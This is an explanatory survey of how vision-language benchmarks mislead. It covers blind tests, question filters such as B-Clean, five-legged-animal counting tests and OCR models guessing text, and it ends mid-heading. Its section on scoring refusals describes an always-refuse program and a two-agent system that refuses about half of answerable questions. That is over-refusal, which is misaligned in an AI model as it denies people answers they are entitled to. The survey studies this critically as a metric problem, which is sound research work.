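### Training on the test set

ReXVQA has a large training set, but most current benchmarks consist only of test questions. Brown and colleagues therefore propose that benchmark designers train a text-only model on the test set itself before releasing it. They divide the questions into five parts, train on the text and answers of four, and test on the fifth. After five rounds, every question has been answered without its image by a model that never trained on it. The improvement over the same model's score before training measures how much of the test is predictable from patterns in its own text and answers.

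On VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of indoor spaces, training raised the blind score of Qwen2-7B from 24.7 to 42.7. On CV-Bench, a test of visual skills such as judging depth, the score rose from 47.3 to 60.3. Programs generated many of these questions from templates, which left strong patterns. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 times they appear.

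On MMMU, by contrast, the score slipped from 34.2 to 33.6. Since there is little to learn from MMMU's answer patterns, GPT-4o's 52.3% on its questions probably reflects what the model already knew. An ordinary blind test cannot distinguish prior knowledge from learnable answer patterns. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored close to 25% on both MMStar (where GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.2%) and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

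The patterns can also mislead people who train models honestly. When Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. Without the second result, the first could be mistaken for a large improvement in spatial understanding.

To reduce the problem, they deleted the 54% of VSI-Bench questions whose answers were easiest to predict from statistics such as the usual size of an object. The trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, which widened the gap from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points, so the increase came from which questions were deleted. The cleaned version still has some predictable answers, and the deletions also changed the mix of question types.

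### Deleting what models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a more drastic filter, B-Clean. Every model in a comparison first answers the benchmark's questions without the images. B-Clean then deletes each question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with images. They applied it to three benchmarks with three models. The arrows show how the score with images changed from the full set to the cleaned one.

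| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Losing three-quarters of a benchmark doesn't prove that most of it was faulty, because B-Clean also deletes questions that models guess correctly. Suppose a benchmark has no textual clues and three models guess independently among four options. The chance that all three miss a question is 0.75³, or 42%, so B-Clean would delete 58% of the questions even though they were sound. With five options, it would delete 49%.

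The blind scores on MMMU-Pro are roughly what we would expect if the models could work out 30% of the answers from text and guessed the rest. If all three models could work out the same 30%, B-Clean would delete those questions plus 58% of the others, leaving about 30% of the benchmark, compared with the actual 25%. On this rough estimate, more than half of the deleted questions were sound.

Cleaning also lowers scores for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. For example, a model might get the answer from the image on 60% of four-option questions and guess on the rest, always guessing the same way. It would score 70% on the full set. B-Clean deletes the questions where its guess is right, which would lower its score to 60%, although its ability to use the image hasn't changed.

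The same selection explains how GPT-5.1 could score 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The remaining questions are all ones it got wrong without the image. Where the image doesn't help, the model is likely to repeat its wrong answer and so do worse than random guessing. A model that ignored every image and always repeated its earlier answer to each question would score zero. Chance may also have contributed, since GPT-5.1 got 37 questions right and guessing would get 48 right on average.

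Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on MMMU-Pro looks odd for a different reason. It scored 68.2% on the questions it had failed without the image and 68.0% overall, which implies about 68% on the deleted questions too. But it had already answered 66% of the deleted questions correctly without the image, so seeing the images would hardly have helped it on these easier questions. The 68.0% makes more sense as a score from the benchmark's harder official format.

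The new rankings also depend on small differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 on the cleaned MMMU-Pro by about five questions, and GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM by about ten. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating scores on the cleaned benchmarks as absolute measures or comparing them with scores from models that were not used in the cleaning.

These results do not include B-Clean's optional step, which trains a text-only model on the deleted questions and any training set, then deletes the remaining questions that model answers correctly. This step could catch patterns that the other models missed, but it cannot restore sound questions lost to lucky guesses. If the extra model also guesses, the expected loss of sound four-option questions rises from 58% to 68%.

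Two older filters were less likely to delete a question because of lucky guesses. MMStar's filter gave 22,401 questions from six benchmarks to eight text-only models and deleted those that more than two models answered correctly. This left 11,607 questions, which three experts helped narrow down to 1,500. Random guessing would remove about 32% of sound questions, which is tolerable with such a large pool. The eight models' low scores on the finished test without images are weak evidence that it requires them, because at most two of the eight could answer each remaining question correctly, which limits their average to 25%. The similar scores of 14 other language models are better evidence because those models weren't used to filter the questions.

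For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues asked four text-only models each question ten times. They deleted a question only if at least three of the models got it right more than five times. If every attempt were an independent guess, this rule would delete almost no questions that need the image. Even if each model repeated one guess for all ten attempts, it would delete only about 5% of them.

They then raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, which lowered the score expected from guessing to 12.8%. GPT-4o's score with images fell from 64.7% to 54.0%. About half of that drop came from fewer lucky guesses, and the rest presumably came from more tempting wrong answers. An ordinary blind test can't be run on the screenshot version, because removing the image also removes the question.

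GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% on MMMU-Pro without seeing the images, which shows that such filters become less effective over time. Yue and colleagues removed the questions that open text-only models from 2024 could answer, but later models know more and may have trained on the published questions. GPT-5.1 also had an easier task because it chose from four options rather than ten.

### When video makes the answers worse

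*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with the mirage score by reporting two differences instead of a ratio. Blind Gap is blind accuracy minus chance, and Visual Gain is accuracy with video minus blind accuracy. The two middle columns of the table of mirage scores show the same differences. The study tested four open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks about traffic accidents. The figures are averages over the models.

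| Benchmark | Blind | With video | Blind Gap | Visual Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 53.3% | 48.6% | 33.3 | −4.6 |
| VRU-Accident | 46.9% | 62.6% | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 30.9% | 42.7% | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| AccidentBench | 30.0% | 33.1% | 4.7 | 3.1 |

On MM-AU, all four models did better without the video. Every question asks for the cause of the accident, and certain phrases recur among the answers. One phrase is correct 234 times, so a model can score well just by choosing common phrases. InternVL2.5 became less accurate as the researchers raised the number of frames from 8 to 64 and then to 256, so a shortage of frames doesn't seem to be the problem.

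VRU-Accident shows why both measures are necessary, since its questions contain strong textual clues but the video still helps a lot. AccidentBench has few such clues, yet video adds little. Its clips can last 16 minutes and the models received only 16 frames, so they may have missed the relevant moment.

Korkut and colleagues also designed a filter to keep questions where the video matters. Each question gets a Shortcut Score, S = T − V. T is high when text-only models answer correctly and confidently, and V is high when adding the video makes multimodal models assign more probability to the right answer. They kept questions with S of at most 0.1. For LLaVA-OneVision, which was not used in the filtering, Visual Gain on MM-AU rose from −0.2 to 7.4 and Blind Gap fell from 25.7 to 10.4. Some of this improvement comes from the selection itself, because the filter favours questions where video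 helped similar models.

The study reports that B-Clean did much worse than the Shortcut Score, with a Visual Gain of −19.9 on MM-AU and −10.7 on VRU-Accident. But under the study's own definitions, its accuracy and Blind Gap for B-Clean give a Visual Gain of +8.6 on MM-AU and +30.6 on VRU-Accident, both higher than with the Shortcut Score. The −10.7 matches the drop in accuracy with video after cleaning, from 63.03% to 52.38%, so the table probably shows the result of the wrong subtraction.

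However, the corrected figures make B-Clean look better than it is. After cleaning, LLaVA-OneVision scored about 15% blind on MM-AU, where chance is 20%, even though other models were used to choose which questions to delete. Models evidently share many of their wrong guesses, which lowers the blind score and makes the gain from video look larger.

### What a blind test shows about one answer

If a model correctly identifies a disease when shown an X-ray and gives the same answer without it, the model did not need the image for that answer. This blind test cannot show whether the model used the image when it was available. The model may have ignored the X-ray, or it may have examined it and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway. The model's explanation doesn't show which happened either, since Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of real images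 and of invented ones.

If the model is wrong without the X-ray and right with it, the image probably made the difference. A single pair of answers is weak evidence, because a model guessing among four options will sometimes be wrong the first time and right the second. Repeating both versions of the question several times, with the options in a different order, makes luck a less likely explanation.

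Even a reliable difference doesn't show which part of the image mattered. The model might recognise the picture from its training, or respond to the type of scan rather than the diseased area. Brown and colleagues note that a test without the image cannot detect shortcuts that involve it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi (2026) argues that cleaning the text cannot remove mirages that arise in a model's visual representations.

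Benchmark totals leave a similar uncertainty. If GPT-5.1's MMMU-Pro scores with and without images are comparable, images turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 28.1% of the questions, the difference between the scores. The figure could be as high as 52.1%, the share the model missed without images, if images also made some right answers wrong. To find out whether a particular answer depends on what the picture shows, a tester has to keep the picture and change the detail that determines the answer.

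## What do models answer when the image contradicts their expectations?

When asked how many legs the puma in a photograph has, a model can recognise the animal, recall that pumas have four legs and answer "four" without counting the legs in the image. A blind test, which withholds the image, misses this shortcut because the model needs the image to identify the animal.

To check whether a model answers from expectation, testers ask how many legs the animal has in two pictures, one of an ordinary puma and one of a puma with five legs. A model that answers "four" both times either missed the fifth leg or detected it and still gave the expected answer. The ordinary picture is a control. If the model gets that wrong too, the problem may be the wording of the question or a failure to recognise the animal.

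Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CDH-Bench*, built 300 such pairs, with odd counts, odd relations (a mouse hunting a cat) and odd attributes (a blue banana). If *N* is a model's accuracy on the normal images and *A* its accuracy on the altered ones, their measures include:

- the drop, *N* − *A*
- the relative drop, (*N* − *A*)/*N*, which is the share of its normal accuracy that the model loses
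- the collapse rate, which is the share of wrong answers on altered images that match the usual fact

The collapse rate separates errors that follow a model's expectations from simple miscounts. A model that says a five-legged puma has four legs has probably relied on what it expected, while one that says six has just miscounted.

HallusionBench (2023), an early test of this kind, paired yes/no questions with 181 hand-altered images. The best model at the time, GPT-4V, scored 31.4%. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) object that such tests often put the expectation into the question. For example, one might ask "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" about a picture in which the cat is smaller. If the model answers wrongly, it is unclear whether the words or the picture misled it.

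### An extra leg, an extra stripe

Vo and colleagues therefore asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" For the animal pictures, one model listed 100 well-known animals, and an image generator drew each from the side and then added a leg. The researchers kept 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals whose legs were clearly visible. They altered logos in a similar way and used programs to draw the flags, boards, illusions and grids.

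The five models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of them scored 100% on the unaltered images. The table shows their average results on the counting questions about the altered images.

| Subject | Change | Correct | Gave the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Changed number of stripes, circles or points | 6.1% | 93.0% |
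| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Lines or circles changed so that the known answer is wrong | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Mean | | 17.1% | 75.7% |

About nine in ten wrong answers matched the expected answer. The illusions raise the mean accuracy because their questions were yes/no and their score also includes the original versions. Without the illusions, the mean accuracy is 11.4%.

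Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions about every subject, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy fell from 100% on the original images to 25.1% on the altered ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. However, the right answer was always "yes" for originals and "no" for altered images, so a general tendency to say "yes" would have caused some of that fall.

Removing the background raised counting accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and cut the share of answers that matched the models' expectations from 75.7% to 35.1%. This meant cutting objects out of photographs and sometimes changing drawn images so much that they no longer resembled the original design. Accuracy rose by less than the expected answers fell because other wrong answers increased from 7% to 27%. Without the familiar setting, the models often tried to count but got it wrong.

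Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which averaged about 31%. It scored 84.7% on chess pieces but only 4.8% on animal legs. Moondream-2B, a very small model trained to mark the position of each object it counts, scored 74.4% on the legs, so the pictures evidently contain enough detail for a model to count correctly.

### Small counts and newer models

A perfect score on the original images shows that a model knows the usual number, but the model may not be able to count. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and a model that can't count that high would still answer correctly from memory. Its failure on a board with 20 lines could then be an ordinary counting error.

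In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by using mostly small numbers. They generated 554 pairs of images covering 379 subjects, such as a giraffe with five heads and a car with six wheels, and checked every pair by hand. Each question offered four options: the usual count, the altered count and two others.

The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on altered ones, while human accuracy fell from 98.9% to 97.5%. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, so one person alone would probably score somewhat lower.

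The models gave the usual count in 39.1% of their answers about altered images and some other wrong count in 11.4%. The usual count therefore made up 77% of their wrong answers (the collapse rate), compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. When the models had to write the number themselves, they still gave the usual count 39.3% of the time, so seeing it among the options was not the cause.

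Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The open models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B did better on the altered images, scoring 64.6% and 62.1%. A high score on ordinary counting questions is therefore a poor guide to which model will answer correctly when the image has been altered.

Models missed removed parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of images with something removed and 22–36% of those with something added. One reason may be that a leg or a wheel is often hidden in ordinary photographs, and models learn to count it anyway. The edited regions in these images were fully visible, but the models were asked how many parts the subject had, not how many were showing.

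The two studies found different effects of model size. Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected answer more often than the smaller ones. In *CounterCount*, larger models usually did better, except for Gemma 3. Larger models may have stronger expectations because they know more, but they may also rely on those expectations less because they perceive images better, so the net effect of size could differ between model families.

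Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested a wider range of changes, including missing objects, altered clothing and brain scans in which the tumour region was replaced with one from another type of scan. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts stated the usual fact before asking the question, which makes the test harder. The models also missed more than a fifth of the questions about the original images, so expectations can't explain all the failures.

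None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation. Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off in their main comparison, so it does not show how well the models perform with reasoning on.

### Changing the prompt, the picture and the attention

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models rely more on the image. The figures are percentage-point changes on the altered images.

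| Change | Models | Accuracy | Usual-count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject's name with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot" | 16 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Strengthen attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

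Changing the name made no difference because the model can recognise a parrot from the picture. Blurring the rest of the parrot helped a little, but much less than removing the background did in the earlier study, because a sharply drawn leg still shows that the subject is a bird.

The last row shows the effect of changing the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each image token influences the next word. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the tokens covering the counted parts received 35% more attention when the model answered correctly than when it was wrong. The researchers doubled or tripled the weight of those tokens, before normalisation, in selected parts of the network. This added no information, so the improvement suggests that the models already had some usable evidence that they underused. However, the researchers picked the best of 12 settings for each model on the same test,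 so the 3.3-point improvement is an upper estimate.

A stronger hint can have a much larger effect. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a four-legged and a five-legged animal, both correctly labelled, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. But every animal in the test had one extra leg, so a model could use the hint to answer "five" for any mammal without counting. The same examples and hint raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 0.2% to 8.3%, and its written reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the labelled examples were right.

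### Questions about things that are not there

A question can also contradict an ordinary photograph, as some in *GroundVQA* do. For example, "What is written on the red sign?" has a false premise if the photograph has no red sign, and the correct response is that there isn't one.

In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) generated false-premise questions for real photographs. One model picked a fact from the image, such as an object, a colour or a spatial relation, and wrote a caption containing it. A second model then wrote two questions, one assuming the fact and one assuming something false in its place. The true-premise questions keep a model from scoring well by objecting to every question.

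The study reports overall accuracy and how often a model was right when it called a premise false or true. These figures imply that about half the premises were false and that the four models without extra training caught very different shares of them. LLaVA-OneVision caught roughly 32% of the false premises and wrongly called 7% of the true ones false. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the shares were 64% and 12%. Training on similar questions raised the share of false premises Qwen caught to about 70% without making it reject more true ones. The models are small, and some labels may be wrong because programs wrote the questions and no human checked them.

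Some questions with a false premise can still be answered. *MMOOC* (2026) includes yes/no questions where the picture shows the answer despite a false or irrelevant remark, such as "Is this a bicycle, given that it was built on the Moon?" asked about a photograph of a bicycle. A model should answer "yes" rather than refuse, and ideally correct the remark.

Other questions have no false premise but ask for something that the image doesn't show, such as the colour of a car hidden behind a lorry. Here the model should abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient.

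### Scoring a refusal

Even when a test includes answerable questions, a program that always replies "I don't know" can do well if the scoring is badly designed.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) makes questions unanswerable by masking or blurring images, rewriting the questions, and introducing contradictions. It uses questions about science, from MMMU, and about long documents, but the same scoring works for everyday scenes. The MMMU part has 300 answerable and 253 unanswerable items. In the table, "pooled accuracy" counts correct answers and correct refusals together.

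| System | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: refused | Pooled accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0% | 100% | 45.8% | 0 |
| Never refuses | 60.6% | 0% | 32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 60.7% | 1.2% | 33.5% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warned about wrong answers and reasoning step by step | 60.7% | 47.6% | 54.7% | 0.26 |
| Same, with a second agent checking answers | 39.0% | 92.1% | 63.3% | 0.29 |

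A program that refuses everything has a higher pooled accuracy than both GPT-5, which scored about 39%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its ordinary prompt. Such a program is useless, so pooled accuracy cannot be used to rank models.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this. Let *R* be the number of correct answers, *N* the correct refusals, *F* the refusals of answerable questions and *W* all other responses, whether wrong answers to answerable questions or any answers to unanswerable ones. Then

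MCC = (*RN* − *WF*) / √((*R* + *W*)(*R* + *F*)(*N* + *W*)(*N* + *F*))

A perfect system scores 1. A program that always refuses gives no correct or wrong answers, so *R*, *W* and the numerator are all zero. The denominator is also zero, and by convention the score is then 0. A program that never refuses also scores 0.

MCC alone doesn't show how a system trades wrong answers against unnecessary refusals. The two-agent system has the highest MCC in the table, but it refused about half of the answerable questions. That might suit someone checking medical records, where a wrong answer could do harm, but it would frustrate someone asking about holiday photos. Testers therefore need to report the first two columns as well.

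A simpler rule is to score questions in pairs. A tester can ask for the colour of a car once when it is visible and once when a lorry hides it, and give credit only if the model answers the first question and abstains on the second. Under this form of group accuracy, a model that always refuses or never refuses scores zero.

With the warning in the prompt, Claude refused far more of the unanswerable questions and gave almost as many correct answers as before. It could evidently recognise many of these questions as unanswerable but tended to answer them anyway unless the prompt discouraged it. Claude also refused more often when the problem was easier to notice. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, it refused 78.5% of the questions rewritten to ask for unavailable information, but only 26.2% of the questions where part of the image was missing.

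### Is it wrong to trust an expectation?

Pumas have four legs, so a model that expects four will almost always be right. Suppose one puma picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and the model mistakes four legs for five in 1% of ordinary pictures. When the model counts five legs, the chance that the picture really shows five is only about 1%, so it should answer "four".

This argument weakens some of the evidence that models override what they see. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image encoder's output in a small LLaVA-OneVision model, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. The full model scored 49.7% and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. The researchers conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence. But evidence that is wrong 5% of the time is too weak to overcome a strong expectation, so the override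 could be reasonable. Unlike the full model, the classifier had also been trained on thousands of these pictures.

The warning in *CounterCount* that some images are altered is a better test, because it leaves much less reason to expect the usual count. Yet with the warning, models' average accuracy on the altered images rose only to 53.8%. People scored about the same with the warning (97.8%) as without it (97.5%), because they could see the parts clearly enough to count them.

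People also rely on expectations when they see poorly. Vo and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of animals and asked them to count the legs. After 0.2 seconds, volunteers gave the correct count for 50% of the altered animals, and 34% of their answers matched the usual number. After two seconds, 93.8% of their answers were correct and only 5% matched the usual number. So the altered pictures were clear, and a longer look was enough to overcome the expectation.

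Editing might also leave traces that confuse models but not people. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because models also failed on flags and boards that programs drew without an image generator. Models from the generator's own family showed no clear advantage or disadvantage on its pictures.

This evidence doesn't show how often the failure matters in ordinary use. Tests on photographs of real oddities, such as a dog that has lost a leg, a hand with six fingers or a car with a wheel missing, would show whether the error rates on edited images carry over to real ones. They would also show whether a model that detects more exceptions starts to report ones that aren't there. Many real oddities involve missing parts, which models in *CounterCount* overlooked most often.

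Photos of natural oddities are hard to collect, as the VQA v2 workers found when they looked for bananas that weren't yellow. Such photos also make comparisons less controlled, because a tester who photographs a three-legged dog can't photograph the same dog in the same pose with four legs and would have to use a similar dog in a similar picture.

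## Do models read the text in an image or guess it?

Models can misread a word because they expect its usual spelling, just as they can miscount legs because they expect the usual number. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) changed "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" in a photograph of a sign and "PULL" to "PULLa" in a photograph of a door. The models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL".

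### Four ways to get text wrong

A model may fail to find the text at all. *ArmorOCR* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI-generated night scene with bamboo and a moon, in which a club's name is blended into the scenery. One model replied that it had looked carefully and found no legible or hidden text.

A model may find the text but misread a character. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model copied προσβολὴν, Greek for "attack", as προσδολὴν, with a delta in place of the beta. The result isn't a word, so a stronger language prior would have helped here.

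A model may also "correct" unlikely text into something more likely. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, showed the misspelling "ayreadl" to DeepSeek-OCR, an open model for transcribing documents, and it wrote "already".

Finally, a model may read the text correctly but let it override the rest of the picture. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP learned from pictures and their captions, and the words in a picture are often a good clue to its caption. But CLIP was choosing from a list of categories, so this result doesn't show how often current models make the same mistake when answering questions. A tester could find out by asking both what the label says and what it is stuck to. A model that makes this mistake would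 answer "iPod" to both.

A single wrong answer rarely shows which of these happened. A model that answers "MOTEL" may have corrected the spelling, or its encoder may have blurred two Ms into one. Separating the causes requires tests that change one thing at a time.

### Sharp print that makes no sense

As with the rare five-legged puma, a careful reader weighs what the marks look like against what the text is likely to say:

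P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text)

Suppose "already" is a million times more likely than "ayreadl" to appear on a page. If the print is so blurred that the marks fit "ayreadl" only 100 times better, "already" is still the better answer, by 10,000 to 1. If the print is sharp, the marks fit "ayreadl" more than a million times better, so the reader should copy it. Clear but misspelled text therefore tests whether a model gives the image enough weight.

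Liang and colleagues turned the text of 112 English pages into clean images, then made versions with misspellings and versions of only random letters. DeepSeek-OCR has several modes, which compress a page into different numbers of visual tokens. Of the three modes in the table, Tiny uses the fewest tokens and Base the most. The figures are precision, the share of the output that is correct.

| Mode | Original text | Two letters swapped in 10% of words | Random letters |
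|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 88.0% | 78.1% | 19.8% |
| Small | 95.2% | 88.1% | 42.1% |
| Base | 97.9% | 93.8% | 61.7% |

If precision counts whole words, a model that got every altered word wrong and read the others as before would lose about 10 points. Tiny lost 9.9 points, so it probably copied almost none of the misspellings. Base lost 4.2, which suggests it copied more than half. More visual detail evidently made the model rely less on its prior.

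The drop on random text is harder to interpret. The strings mixed capital and small letters, and pairs such as "W" and "w" differ only in size. A language model also needs more tokens to write a random string than a common word, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. Other systems' scores on the same pages help show how much these difficulties matter.

| System | Original text | Random letters |
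|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| MonkeyOCR (3B) | 97.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 98.1% | 46.9% |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8% | 38.0% |

PaddleOCR-v5 is a traditional pipeline that first finds the text and then recognises it. Its 89.5% accuracy on the random strings shows that they were legible. It was also the least accurate of the five on ordinary text, where knowledge of language helps the other systems. Liang and colleagues conclude that all the models that go straight from image to text depend heavily on priors, but MonkeyOCR's larger version lost only 17 points.

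They also attribute most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes to "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition", which goes too far. Even Tiny must get a good deal of information from the image, because a language prior alone could not reproduce 88% of an unfamiliar page. The prior then fills in what the compression lost, which works on normal English but fails on nonsense.

Karamolegkou and colleagues ran a similar test on Ancient Greek and Arabic, comparing five open multimodal models with two traditional recognisers, Kraken and Tesseract. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. Shuffling the order of the words hardly mattered. The median increase was at most 1.7 percentage points for any model in either language. Scrambling the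 letters had a much larger effect:

| Systems | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Five multimodal models | +12.6 to +42.5 points | +10.6 to +26.2 points |
| Two traditional recognisers | +2.8 to +6.1 points | +2.5 to +5.7 points |

The models could have been correcting the scrambled words into real ones, but Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that they may just be worse at reading unfamiliar strings. A model that misreads one nonsense string as another would also make many errors without correcting anything.

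To test for guessing more directly, they took errors from real Greek scans and measured how much the image had raised the probability of what the model wrote. A guess based on language should be nearly as probable without the image. In olmOCR-2-7B, a model trained for OCR, the image raised the probability less when the model substituted a whole word than when it confused similar-looking letters, as expected if the model was guessing words. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, so a fluent wrong word doesn't prove that a model ignored the image. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the difference was too small to be reliable.

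Most of the models' misreadings weren't real words. Only 27% in Greek and 45% in Arabic matched a form in the study's word lists. The shares for the traditional recognisers were lower, at 17–21% in Greek and 22–34% in Arabic. The word lists were limited, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also tested a language prior without any image, by giving a language model only the finished transcriptions and asking it to correct them. The corrections significantly improved the Greek transcriptions from four of the seven systems but worsened the Arabic transcriptions from six of the seven. Correcting text by plausibility therefore helps in some settings, but users can't assume that it will.

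### Signs and labels

Text in photographs is often smaller and more varied than text on a printed page. Liu and colleagues built TextHalu-Bench from 1,730 samples of such text, choosing incomplete words, isolated numbers and rare strings that a model is unlikely to guess. People scored 96.8 and GPT-4o scored 45.3 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and extra text. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark also includes hidden letters, faint print and odd fonts, so its low scores combine failures to find or read the text with cases where a model replaced it with something more likely.

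The researchers also compared the probabilities of the wrong and right tokens at each layer of the language model. In some middle layers, the right token was more probable even though the final answer was wrong. Layers with more attention on the text region tended to favour the wrong token less.

They then mixed 10% of the output of the layer most focused on the text into the final layer. This raised the small Qwen2.5-VL model's score from 48.3 to 53.8 and raised Mini-Monkey, another small model, from 46.5 to 50.6. LLaVA-NeXT gained only 0.6. As in *CounterCount*, the first two models evidently had some information that they didn't use, but most of their errors remained.

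### Text disguised from models

Other tests use text that people can read but models have difficulty reading. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VACoT*, made a small one called AdvOCR. They started with 1,241 images from known model failures and well-known online examples, and removed those that both Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5 read correctly. From the roughly 200 left, they picked the most representative. They then added synthetic images based on the same tricks and wrote questions intended to make GPT-5 fail or hesitate. The final test has 100 questions about real-world and synthetic images.

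On the first attempt, Qwen3-VL-plus did best among the commercial models, answering 24% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 got 17%, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 15% and Claude Sonnet 4 got 3%. Scores rose only moderately when models had five attempts at each question and needed just one to be correct. The best commercial score was then 30%, from ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision.

Cao and colleagues later tested newer models on AdvOCR. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 38%, Kimi-K3 31% and Gemini 3 Flash 30%. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on each score is nearly 10 points, so the ranking could easily change with another set of questions. GPT-5 is at a disadvantage because AdvOCR's makers used it to choose the images.

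Cao and colleagues' own test, AdvSpot, is larger, with 383 images and 389 questions, and records where the text is. Two annotators independently marked and transcribed the text in each candidate image, and the researchers kept only the regions where the annotators agreed. A model wrote a question about each region, and experts reviewed each question twice. The results for AdvOCR and AdvSpot don't include a human score, but the annotators' agreement is reasonable evidence that people can read AdvSpot's text, at least when they are looking for it.

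The test covers 13 types of difficult text. The table shows the accuracy of two recent commercial models and of Qwen3-VL-8B before and after the training, described below, that turned it into ArmorOCR. Each type has 30 or 35 examples, so one answer changes a score by about three percentage points.

| Type of text | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6-sol | Qwen3-VL-8B | ArmorOCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, glare or bad exposure from the camera | 73% | 23% | 40% | 43% |
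| Blur, compression or noise added later | 80% | 33% | 53% | 60% |
| Rotated or in perspective | 66% | 40% | 49% | 54% |
| Mirrored | 23% | 20% | 20% | 47% |
| Tiny | 77% | 51% | 60% | 57% |
| Stylised, with split or cut-off strokes | 63% | 37% | 30% | 27% |
| Irregular handwriting | 67% | 40% | 37% | 47% |
| Letters built from symbols | 9% | 3% | 0% | 69% |
| Letters formed by dots | 40% | 10% | 23% | 63% |
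| Letters formed by lines | 17% | 3% | 3% | 54% |
| Blended into an AI-generated scene | 9% | 0% | 6% | 83% |
| Low contrast | 74% | 37% | 46% | 43% |
| Covered by a pattern | 33% | 3% | 27% | 67% |
| All questions | 48% | 23% | 30% | 57% |

An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference text, even with other words around it. This rule is lenient, since a model could pass by listing several possible readings.

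### Text that models find but cannot read

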